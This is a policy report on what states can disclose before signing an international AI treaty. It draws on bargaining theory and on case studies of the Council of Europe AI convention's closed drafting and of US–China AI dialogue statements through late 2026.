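# Disclosing national commitments before an international AI agreement is signed

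## What states can disclose before signing a treaty, to whom and when

Governments usually take months or years to negotiate a treaty, and during that time each knows things the others do not: the worst terms it would accept, the commitments it is ready to make, and the facts about the weapons, factories or laboratories that the treaty would limit. Each has to decide how much of this to reveal before it signs. If a government reveals too little, it may miss an agreement that every party wanted, or end up with limits that nobody can check. Revealing too much may weaken its bargaining position or show a rival where to attack.

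Governments negotiating an agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would face the same choice. If the agreement limited compute, the processing power used to train and run these systems, each state would want to know how much the others already had. One way to handle this problem is staged disclosure, in which states reveal positions, proposed commitments or data in agreed steps, each to a defined audience, before anyone signs. No government appears to have set out such a scheme for AI under that name, but negotiators in other fields have used parts of it for a century.

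### From mandate to entry into force

Talks start from a mandate, which is a set of instructions on what a delegation may seek and concede. Each government writes its delegation's mandate, sometimes with its legislature's approval. In talks among many states, the participants may also agree on a joint mandate that sets the subject. States next make opening offers, which are specific commitments they say they will take on, usually on condition that others do the same. The United States announced its proposed ratio of naval strength at a public session in Washington in 1921, whereas trade negotiators commonly exchange tariff offers in confidence. Delegations then turn the offers into a draft text.

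The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, sets rules for adopting and finalizing a treaty's text. The states that drew up the text adopt it by unanimous consent or, at an international conference, by a vote of two-thirds of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. They then establish the text as authentic and definitive, often by initialling it. After that, a state that wants to change the text has to go back to the other states.

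Signature comes next. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, but for most major treaties a state takes on the obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature. Even then, the treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, on the date or under the conditions set in its text. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it.

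Article 18 of the Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified the treaty has the same duty until it enters into force, provided that this is not unduly delayed. A government that signed a treaty freezing stockpiles at their present size could hardly double its own the next month, but Article 18 does not oblige it to report the stockpile's size, admit inspectors or start making cuts. Negotiating states that want any of these steps before the treaty enters into force can agree under Article 25 to apply part of it provisionally.

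Before signature, states do not have even the duty of restraint. A state that shares data while the text is still in draft therefore gives it to counterparts who have no obligations to it under the treaty and may still leave the talks. What states say at this stage can nevertheless have two legal consequences. Article 49 lets a state treat its consent as invalid if another negotiating state's fraud induced it to join, and a false inventory could well count as fraud. Article 32 lets anyone interpreting an ambiguous treaty consult the preparatory work, so a position that a delegation put on record during the talks can be used years later as evidence of what the words mean.

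### Four objects and four audiences

A state can disclose several kinds of information separately before it signs a treaty, though discussions of openness in diplomacy tend to treat them as one. Its reservation point is the worst set of terms it would accept. An offer is what it proposes to do. Baseline data describe what it holds or runs on a set date, and inspectors would later measure compliance against them. The draft text is what the negotiators write together. A government may want to publish the draft text but conceal its reservation point, or give inspectors its baseline data but show its parliament only a total.

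A state can disclose to four audiences. The counterpart is the other state or states in the negotiation. A trusted third party might be a mediator, an international secretariat or an inspectorate that keeps what it receives confidential. The legislature will often have to approve the treaty. The public includes the press, firms, outside experts and every foreign government not taking part in the negotiation. The grid below gives the main effect of disclosing each object to each audience.

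| | Counterpart | Trusted third party | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reservation point** | Will offer that much and no more | Can look for overlap between the two sides' limits, if both report honestly | Can say what would pass, but may leak | Tells the counterpart too, and makes any later retreat look like defeat |
| **Offer** | Can answer with an offer of its own | Can hold conditional offers and release them together | Learns early what the state might give up | Makes the offer hard to withdraw, and gives opponents time to organise |
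| **Baseline data** | Can judge what a limit would mean in practice, and may find targets | Can check the figures without spreading them | Can judge what a limit would cost | Outside experts can test the figures, and so can adversaries |
| **Draft text** | Already has it | Can check wording and consistency | Can press for changes while changes are still possible | Those whom the rules would affect can find errors and object |

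States can also choose when to disclose each item to each recipient, and a staged disclosure scheme sets that order in advance. Two states might agree to lodge their baseline data with an inspectorate before either makes an offer, exchange totals once both have made offers, exchange locations after initialling the text, and publish the text a set number of weeks before signature. Each step would give a state a chance to see whether the other had kept its word before going further.

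### Why a state hides what it would accept

The political scientist James Fearon supplied the standard account of why governments do not simply tell each other where they stand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from a puzzle. War is costly for both sides, so some settlement should always exist that both would prefer to fighting; why do rational leaders sometimes fail to find it? One of his two main answers was private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it. (The other was the difficulty of making promises that a state will still want to keep later.)

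In his simplest model, state A imposes a settlement and state B either accepts it or fights. If A knows B's reservation point, the worst settlement B would accept rather than fight, A imposes exactly that. There is no war, but B gets nothing beyond its minimum. If A does not know B's costs of fighting, a larger demand gains A more if B accepts but raises the risk of war. Under broad conditions, A's best choice carries some risk of war.

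Fearon then let B make an announcement before A moves, assuming that the announcement itself does not affect either side's payoff. If A eased its demand whenever B sounded tough, every B would sound tough, resolute or not, and A would learn nothing. In any equilibrium where A does not choose at random, A therefore makes the same demand whatever B announces. Fearon's historical example was July 1914, when the German foreign secretary, Jagow, cabled his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on German leaders, who expected to hear it whether or not Russia meant it.

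On Fearon's account, a state's words carry information when they involve a sacrifice or risk that a less determined state would not accept. His examples were building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and risking a political penalty at home if the statement proves false. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly where states deal with each other often enough to have a reputation to protect. Fearon was writing about war, which usually does more harm than a failed treaty negotiation, but states have the same incentive to overstate their minimum terms in both.

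### Sealed offers: a worked example

A small bargaining problem shows how much states can lose this way. State A would lose *c* by accepting a limit on some programme. State B would gain *v* from the limit and could compensate A with money or concessions elsewhere. Both *c* and *v* are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each state knows only its own number. A submits a sealed demand *a*, and B submits a sealed offer *b*. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the limit takes effect and B compensates A by the midpoint of the two figures. Otherwise there is no deal. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this procedure in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

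Honest figures would produce an agreement whenever *v* exceeds *c*, but honesty does not pay. Suppose A raises its demand slightly. In every case where a deal still happens, A gains half of the increase. In the borderline case, where the higher demand kills the deal, it loses the whole margin *a* − *c*. In the equilibrium where both states follow straight-line rules, B's offers spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4, and A does best where these two effects balance:

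*a* − *c* = ½(¾ − *a*), which gives *a* = ⅔*c* + ¼.

B's offer, calculated the same way, is *b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12. It reaches A's demand only when *v* − *c* is at least ¼. If the limit costs A 0.40 and is worth 0.60 to B, A demands about 0.52 and B offers about 0.48, so they reach no agreement, although any payment between 0.40 and 0.60 would have left both better off.

A worthwhile deal exists half the time, but the states reach one with probability 9/32, so 7/16 of the worthwhile deals fail. Because these are the deals with the smallest gains, the states still get an expected gain of 9/64, about 84 per cent of the 1/6 that full honesty would yield.

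A neutral mediator who takes both figures in private and orders the deal whenever *v* exceeds *c* can recover the rest only with outside money, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). For a state to report its true figure, the report must not move the price against it. The mediator can arrange this by charging B only A's cost *c* and paying A the full value *v*, but then it pays out *v* − *c* more than it collects on every deal. When both figures are uniformly distributed, the average shortfall is 1/6, as large as the gain from agreement itself, and no other scheme that always reaches the worthwhile deals needs a smaller subsidy. Without a subsidy, no procedure does better in this case than the 9/64 achieved by sealed offers.

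The theorem rests on assumptions that real talks only partly meet. It assumes that the parties meet once to negotiate one issue, that either can walk away, and that neither can be certain beforehand that any deal is worth having. If both knew that the benefit always exceeded the cost, they could agree on a fixed price between the two ranges. Treaty negotiators can also trade across many issues and will meet again. The fractions are therefore illustrative and should not be read as an estimate of how many treaties fail. But in treaty talks too, confidentiality alone does not make a government honest about its reservation point, even if the mediator is entirely trustworthy.

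### Facts that others can check

Inspectors can count the missiles in a silo field or the chips in a building, but they cannot observe what terms a government would accept. A state that can prove its count does not need an incentive to report it truthfully. If states with small stockpiles would willingly prove how small they are, others will suspect that a state that refuses has a large one. Sharing this baseline data therefore offers a way around part of the problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because the states can stop arguing about the facts.

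States often decline to disclose their capabilities. Fearon noted that governments do this when disclosure would make them militarily vulnerable. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his forces had about a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked at once. Much of the difference came from Japan's private knowledge of its own army and of Russian weaknesses in the region. Sharing that knowledge might have led Russia to compromise, but it might also have helped Russia prepare for war.

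In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because the transparency needed to verify compliance can also expose a state to attack. If any monitoring thorough enough to verify compliance would also put a state's security at too much risk, states keep arming even when both would prefer fewer arms. A state that had to declare where it keeps its AI chips would face the same trade-off. This is also a reason to disclose totals and precise locations at different points in a schedule, since a total reveals the size of a programme but not where to attack it.

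A third party can help here, though it could not with reservation points. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* uses the term "adaptation costs" for the harm a state suffers when others change their behaviour in response to what it reveals. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States won diplomatic support by releasing its intelligence on the Soviet missiles. In internal assessments in 1963, it concluded that the release had also taught the Soviet Union a good deal about American collection methods. In 1978, the United States withheld clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can receive sensitive material, analyse it and act on it without releasing it widely.

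Carnegie and Carson's evidence concerns violations of existing rules, but it may plausibly extend to baseline data disclosed before signature. An inspectorate could confirm that a declaration is accurate while showing the counterpart only the confirmation. But the inspectorate would have to exist, with staff and secure systems, before the treaty that would normally create it. Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments choose what to hand over, and that those with the most information gain influence over the institution.

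### The negotiator's second table

So far this report has treated each state as a single person with a single minimum. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, instead modeled negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other at Level I, and each must then win approval at Level II from whoever at home can block the result. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that would pass at home. A treaty is possible only where the win-sets overlap. The Level II actors need not be a parliament. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. The model therefore also applies to governments without competitive elections.

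A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could be ratified at home, can strengthen a government's bargaining position but also makes a deal harder to reach. Its negotiators can refuse further concessions by saying that the legislature would never accept them. American officials did this in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when they repeatedly pointed out that 67 senators would have to agree. A government may therefore want to reveal its domestic constraints or exaggerate them, which complicates disclosure. If both sides shrink their win-sets so far that they no longer overlap, the talks deadlock.

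Hiding the constraints also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, where a negotiator promises in good faith and cannot deliver. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs valuation method known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Briefing legislators during the talks lowers that risk, because the government can learn what they would pass and avoid promising anything else.

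Binding instructions, unlike consultation, can prevent an agreement, as an example from Putnam shows. A legislature is considering two possible treaties, X and Y. Of the legislators, 45 per cent prefer X to no treaty and no treaty to Y; another 45 per cent prefer Y to no treaty and no treaty to X; the remaining 10 per cent like Y best, then X, then no treaty. Either treaty would pass a yes-or-no vote with 55 per cent. But if the legislature had to choose a mandate in advance, Y would beat X, also with 55 per cent, and the delegation would leave with orders to reject X. If the other state could accept only X, the mandate would prevent an agreement that both countries would have ratified.

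Bargaining in public can also make agreement harder. Stasavage's *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) uses a formal model to compare negotiations that constituents can watch with those they cannot. Watching helps constituents hold a representative to account, but it also gives him a reason to take a harder line than he privately thinks wise, to show whose side he is on, and talks then break down more often. Much earlier, the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau had blamed publicity for turning diplomacy into a propaganda contest, and Henry Kissinger had run a private channel to the Soviet ambassador alongside the State Department's formal talks (Wanis-St. John, *Back Channel Negotiation*, 2016).

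Opening formal meetings to the public may not make a negotiation more transparent. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a study of the Council of the European Union from 1990 to 2019, argues that public meetings give negotiators an incentive to move sensitive business into informal settings such as breaks. The public would then see more of the meetings but less of the bargaining. This is a good reason to doubt the value of cameras in the negotiating room, but it has little bearing on whether governments should publish their opening offers or the draft text.

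### The case for publicity

The first argument for openness is that the people bound by a treaty did not negotiate it and cannot judge or correct terms they cannot see. In January 1918, after the Allies' secret wartime agreements had been published, President Woodrow Wilson put "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" first in his peace programme. Donaldson (2017) traces the idea's later history in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*. Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to register every new treaty with the League's secretariat, which would publish it. No treaty was to be binding until it was registered, a condition Wilson had contributed.

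His slogan combines two demands, for public treaties and for public negotiations. When a treaty is secret, citizens and other states do not know what a government has promised. Secret negotiations conceal how the parties reached an agreement, even if the final text is published. The League rule addressed only secret treaties, and Wilson spent much of 1919 settling the peace terms in closed meetings. The rule also left room for states to keep commitments secret. In 1920 France and Belgium concluded a military accord and registered only the letters in which they approved it. The League's secretary-general decided that his staff would have to rely on the two governments' word that the accord contained nothing contrary to the Covenant.

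Today's milder rule, Article 102 of the UN Charter, still requires states to register their treaties, but the only penalty is that they cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a UN body. Under Article 80 of the Vienna Convention, states register treaties after they enter into force. International law therefore protects the public against secret commitments but gives it no right to see a text while governments can still change it.

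That gap is serious because ratification is a yes-or-no vote. A legislature that first reads a treaty after signature can only reject it or accept clauses it would have asked to change. Early publication lets affected groups and independent specialists find mistakes while they are still easy to fix. This matters more when the subject is technical and officials know less about it than the firms they intend to regulate. Secrecy protects delicate compromises, but it also shields weak arguments and failed policies from criticism, and outsiders cannot tell which of these a government is keeping secret.

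States that are not part of the negotiations also have a stake in them. World Trade Organization procedures encourage the parties to a trade dispute to settle in private consultations, and *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this privacy lets them make deals at other countries' expense. A private bilateral deal on frontier AI could similarly harm every state that buys chips or AI services from the two parties. A disclosure rule therefore can't be judged only by how often states reach agreement under it, because some of the agreements that privacy makes easier are bad for outsiders.

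Publicity can also help the bargain itself. Abandoning a commitment made before voters is politically damaging for a leader, which on Fearon's account makes the commitment more credible than a private assurance. The negotiation scholar Mikhail Troitskiy built on this point in a talk summarised in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*. He advised negotiators to begin in confidence, so that they can explore trade-offs, and then at chosen moments to publish just enough, such as a guiding principle or a reciprocal step, to make progress hard to reverse. Meanwhile, they should brief legislators and allies privately, so that the final terms do not surprise the people who must approve them.

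Troitskiy was most wary of semi-secret talks, in which the public knows that negotiations are under way but not what positions the parties hold. His example was the American attempt to mediate between Russia and Ukraine in 2025. After the Alaska meeting that August, American leaders announced progress and predicted a summit between the two countries, which the Kremlin soon ruled out for the near term. Because Moscow had no position on record, it could move toward a deal and back away with few consequences, and the mediator took the blame. This is one observer's reading of an unfinished peace process, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

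The arguments for secrecy and for publicity mostly concern different rows of the grid, so they conflict less often than their advocates suppose. Fearon's reasoning supports keeping the reservation point secret, and Coe and Vaynman's supports withholding sensitive baseline data. The democratic case for publicity is strongest for the draft text, which counterparts already have and which contains no targets. The arguments do conflict over offers, because publishing an offer makes it credible but, for the same reason, hard to improve or withdraw.

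## The AI talks held so far: the Council of Europe convention and the US–China dialogue

Governments have so far completed one binding treaty specifically about AI. While negotiating it, states published several drafts but tried to keep their own positions confidential. The United States and China have also been talking about AI since 2024. They have announced the talks but published no treaty text and disclosed little else. Neither set of talks has tried to limit frontier AI, but both show how much governments have been willing to reveal about AI and to whom.

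The Council of Europe, which negotiated the treaty, is a 46-state organisation that is separate from the European Union and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2022 it assigned a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to draft a binding convention. Member states could vote. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-voting observers, and companies, academics and civil society groups could speak at plenary meetings. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) concluded from seven interviews, mostly with participants, that the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks.

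The convention obliges its parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cap compute or require states to declare what systems they run, so the negotiators did not have to exchange baseline data. They only had to decide how much of their positions and the draft text to disclose.

### Moving the drafting behind closed doors

Civil society groups had attended every meeting of the expert committee that did the preparatory work from 2019 to 2021. The new committee had a first text, the "zero draft", by August 2022. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that detailed drafting would move to a states-only group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quoted Euractiv's explanation that this was "based on a request of the US to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous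 sources said the committee had never formally agreed to the change. According to them, the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal in the minutes as if the committee had decided on it, because the Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign.

According to Hoxtell's interviewees, the United Kingdom and some EU member states joined the United States in wanting a closed group, and the Commission, which had at first favoured open drafting, gave way. Governments defended the change by saying that a smaller group would work faster, which mattered because they hoped to finish by the end of 2023. They also expected delegations to speak more candidly. Leaks of information and positions, which had also occurred in several trade negotiations, were complicating the talks.

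Closing the group prompted a further leak. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published the zero draft and the comments that states, companies and civil society groups had submitted by September 2022. It said this would offer some transparency about a process that now excluded civil society. The documents predated the closed group, so they showed what some states had wanted at the outset but not the bargaining that followed.

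That month, Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that the closed group was at odds with the committee's own terms of reference. The preparatory committee had let civil society into its meetings for two years and had still agreed on the basic elements of a convention. They also thought the Council of Europe had followed the wrong precedent, its 2001 Cybercrime Convention, which dealt with cooperation between police forces. In their view, its data protection convention, recently updated with civil society's participation, was a closer match for a treaty about rights. They complained too that many delegates now handled economic policy at home and were not human rights experts, which would make outside advice more valuable.

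Their comparison with the preparatory committee is not entirely fair, because that committee wrote an outline and did not have to settle what each state would accept. Its members therefore had less reason to hide their positions. The point about terms of reference is harder to answer. Hoxtell, writing after the talks had ended, agreed that the exclusion went against the committee's mandate to give civil society a meaningful role.

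The committee made drafts of the treaty public during the negotiations. Its chair prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, and the committee published it the next month. After a first reading, in which observers commented on all the substantive chapters, the chair produced the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, which included provisions that delegations had provisionally agreed on. Hoxtell notes that company representatives came to far fewer plenary meetings once that draft was out. They could see that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them, so publishing the draft seems to have reassured a group that might otherwise have lobbied against the treaty.

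Civil society groups had a harder time between the published versions. The drafting group's documents were confidential, so observers could not show them to their own members and ask for advice. When Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) appeared, it carried a note that the organisation, although an official observer, had based its comments solely on public documents. Before the last plenary, in March 2024, CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy* warned that civil society representatives would have less than 24 hours to read the revised text and make their final comments. (CAIDP is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.)

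So states had published the draft text and kept their offers among themselves, roughly in line with the arguments for publicity and secrecy. But outsiders can correct a draft only if they have time to study it, and the committee's schedule often left them very little.

### Leaked positions and the final treaty

The leaked papers let readers compare what some states wanted in 2022 with what they got. The Council of Europe's leaked *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists submissions from seven member states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) and from Japan. It contains nothing from the two parties that mattered most, the United States and the European Commission. Euractiv reported that the Commission told EU governments in August 2022 to stop engaging in the negotiations until it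 had its own mandate, which may be why only two of the 27 commented.

Whether the treaty should cover private companies became one of the most contentious issues. Statewatch reported that the zero draft would apply only to AI systems operated by the public sector, but the comments on it suggest that its scope was less clear-cut. Türkiye observed that certain provisions applied to "public and private sectors", and the Council of Europe's commission against racism regretted that the *stricter* rules applied only to the public sector. Several delegations wanted companies covered. The United Kingdom, in comments it described as initial views at official level, did not ask for this and stressed the need to avoid unnecessary burdens on business.

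Negotiators later argued over whether the treaty should cover companies unless a state opted out, or only if a state opted in. The EU wanted an opt-out, which matched its own AI Act. The United States insisted on an opt-in, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and largely prevailed. In the final text, reproduced by the Council of the EU (2024), Article 3 applies the convention to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so when it signs or ratifies.

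That last rule allows a state to sign the treaty without saying what it will do about the most disputed point. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* recorded only three such declarations by 23 October 2026. At signature, Norway said that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" without describing them. The EU said at ratification that it would apply the principles through the AI Act. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had made no such declaration. Hoxtell points out that this suited the United States, which could sign without openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty.

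The final text moved further from the zero draft on national security. The zero draft excluded AI used for purposes related to "national defense". Japan doubted that anyone could identify such systems at the design stage, since the same system can usually serve civilian and military ends, and asked how "national defense" differed from the broader "national security". Article 3 of the final text also excludes national security activities, but says states are expected to conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law.

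Hoxtell's interviewees described a disagreement over national security that does not appear in the leaked papers. They said that the United States, though it had asked for secrecy, argued for the treaty to cover national security rather than for the wider exemption. American officials reasoned that governments which abuse human rights could then join only by accepting obligations on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree to this, because EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility. The United States eventually accepted that those governments would not change their position.

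In its comments, Japan also listed 16 paragraphs of the zero draft as too ambitious and doubted that they were feasible. The 16 included all three paragraphs on prohibited AI practices, one of which would have banned certain uses of social scoring to decide who gets essential services. Sweden had asked why the draft singled out these practices. The final convention leaves bans on particular uses to national authorities. Japan got much of what it wanted on this point, although it is unclear from the comments whether its objection was decisive.

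There is little evidence that the leak damaged the bargain. Of the eight states whose comments Statewatch listed, Andorra, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have since signed, and Malta and Sweden are covered through the EU's signature. Azerbaijan and Türkiye have not signed, but there is no sign that the leak was the reason. The comments were mostly early, technical and phrased as questions, which a state can drop without embarrassment. A leak of final offers in 2024 might have done more harm.

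### Whether secrecy bought the American signature

The United States asked for a closed drafting group, got one, and signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius. If Euractiv's sources were right, the secretariat believed that closing the group would help persuade the United States to sign. But the United States probably had a stronger reason to sign, because it had won the argument over private companies. Its negotiators had said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI, because existing American law gave the executive no authority to regulate most private AI development. They told the other delegations that the opt-in was the only way Washington could sign.

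This is the tactic Putnam described, in which a government uses its limited options at home to win concessions abroad. It works only if the other side knows about the constraint, so the United States had good reason to disclose this part of its position to its counterparts. The position also became public. Hoxtell cites, among other reports, a June 2023 Euractiv article whose headline said that the United States was pushing to water down the treaty. The United States still signed it fifteen months later.

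Secrecy may still have helped in smaller ways. The United States could drop its demand on national security without publicly backing down, and EU governments could accept the opt-in without defending each step to the groups that opposed it. Stasavage's model, in which representatives take harder positions when constituents are watching, would predict both. But there is no direct evidence for either, and the negotiators Hoxtell interviewed had an interest in defending the procedure they had chosen.

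The drawbacks are easier to identify. Civil society groups had to repeat their written comments in plenary to be sure that delegations had noted them. They still won some changes, including a requirement for human rights impact assessments, but they lost on companies and national security, the two issues that mattered most to them, and did not see how states settled either. In a statement carried by Irish Tech News when the convention opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general credited "the open and inclusive approach by which it was drafted", although civil society groups had protested against their exclusion.

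The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, also gave its opinion late, on 16 April 2024, a month after negotiators had settled the text. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Assembly welcomed the draft but proposed several amendments and objected that it did not cover public and private bodies equally. Because the negotiators had already reached their compromise, the Assembly instead asked member states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it.

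The other parties' gains from conceding on companies also look less valuable than they did in 2024. A government participant in the talks told Hoxtell that the United States was highly unlikely to ratify the convention under President Trump. The Biden administration had negotiated within its existing executive powers while Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. A delegation that relies on executive authority can sign without consulting its legislature much, but the next president can abandon the policy just as easily.

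### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, some 20 months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from the 15 members that have signed individually.

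The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, it would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, considered why ratification has been so slow. It drew on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", a binding instrument that for now serves mainly as a signal. A government gains some reputation by signing, while ratification may require a vote in parliament, consultation between ministries and new domestic rules. Entry into force would also create a Conference of the Parties to interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out, and some governments may be wary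 of the expectations this body could develop.

Neither explanation has much to do with closed drafting, and no evidence shows that secrecy made parliaments hostile. The vagueness of the commitments may matter more. A government that signs without saying how it will treat companies must still settle that question at home before it ratifies, and the groups that disagreed about it during the talks will probably disagree again.

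Under the convention's follow-up system, the parties that ratify first will write the conference's rules and set the pattern for what states report. Hoxtell thought that extensive reporting could be one of the treaty's most useful results but might deter states that have yet to ratify. No state had to report anything before signature, so none knows how demanding the others will want these reports to be.

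### Washington and Beijing

China took no part in the Council of Europe talks. It agreed to separate talks with the United States when President Biden and President Xi met in California in November 2023, and envoys from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said that its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government publicly indicated what it might accept.

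Biden and Xi went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only this decision and included no way to verify compliance. Both sides gave up little by making it, since neither had claimed to want to give the decision to a machine. On Fearon's account, such a statement is weak evidence of how a state would behave under pressure, though later negotiators can build on the agreed wording.

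The next public step came after President Trump received Xi in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet that the White House released on 25 September. The two countries would set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had concentrated on it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

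The two governments used different terms for the arrangement. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the two leaders had agreed to use it. China's statement of 26 September instead called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). A Reuters report that month said that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of adopting it.

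The difference could matter in practice, because governments have to know which systems and events an incident channel covers before they can use it reliably. If "super intelligence" means all AI, as it seems to in the White House's usage, the channel is very broad. A reader who takes the term in its ordinary sense, as a system far more capable than people, might think the channel covers nothing that exists yet. Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in November without going into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

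### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

That conversation took place on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, where the two presidents met for about an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Bessent described the outcome on American television the next day, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He listed an agreement on military AI among the main achievements of Trump's trip and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

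Bessent gave more than one version of what the agreement covered. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and he later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a ship's automatic defences against incoming missiles. The last might require only that an officer approve the start of a campaign, and could leave every later decision to software.

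The Chinese account was shorter and more general than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology "under human control". This statement does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua reported it as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement between the two men. It is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

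Either country would have little to rely on if it wanted to hold the other to the Shenzhen understanding. The public record consists of remarks by the US treasury secretary and a summary by a Chinese news agency. American law requires the executive to report certain non-binding deals to Congress, but this requirement probably does not cover a spoken understanding.

BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, also reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim needs more caution than Bessent's, which came from a named official who had been on the trip. The phrase does not appear in AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview or in the words Rediff attributed to Xinhua, and BigGo Finance did not say what the guardrails were. It may be a loose description of the military understanding. The phrase is not evidence of a separate agreement until one of the governments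 uses and explains it.

### What each government says about binding rules

In Shenzhen on the day of the meeting, Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States led the world in the technology and had to be careful with its "bad elements". He then said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's July speech in Shanghai, where he called for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. Xi also promoted open-source AI and, at a later summit, proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

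Trump's statement looks like a refusal to negotiate any binding limit. It may also be an opening position, since his administration had agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel two months earlier and was about to announce a commitment on military AI. Xi's speeches are friendlier to international governance but just as unclear about what China would accept. According to The Daily Jagran, they dealt with access to AI and cooperation on it, and Xi did not offer to limit China's most advanced systems.

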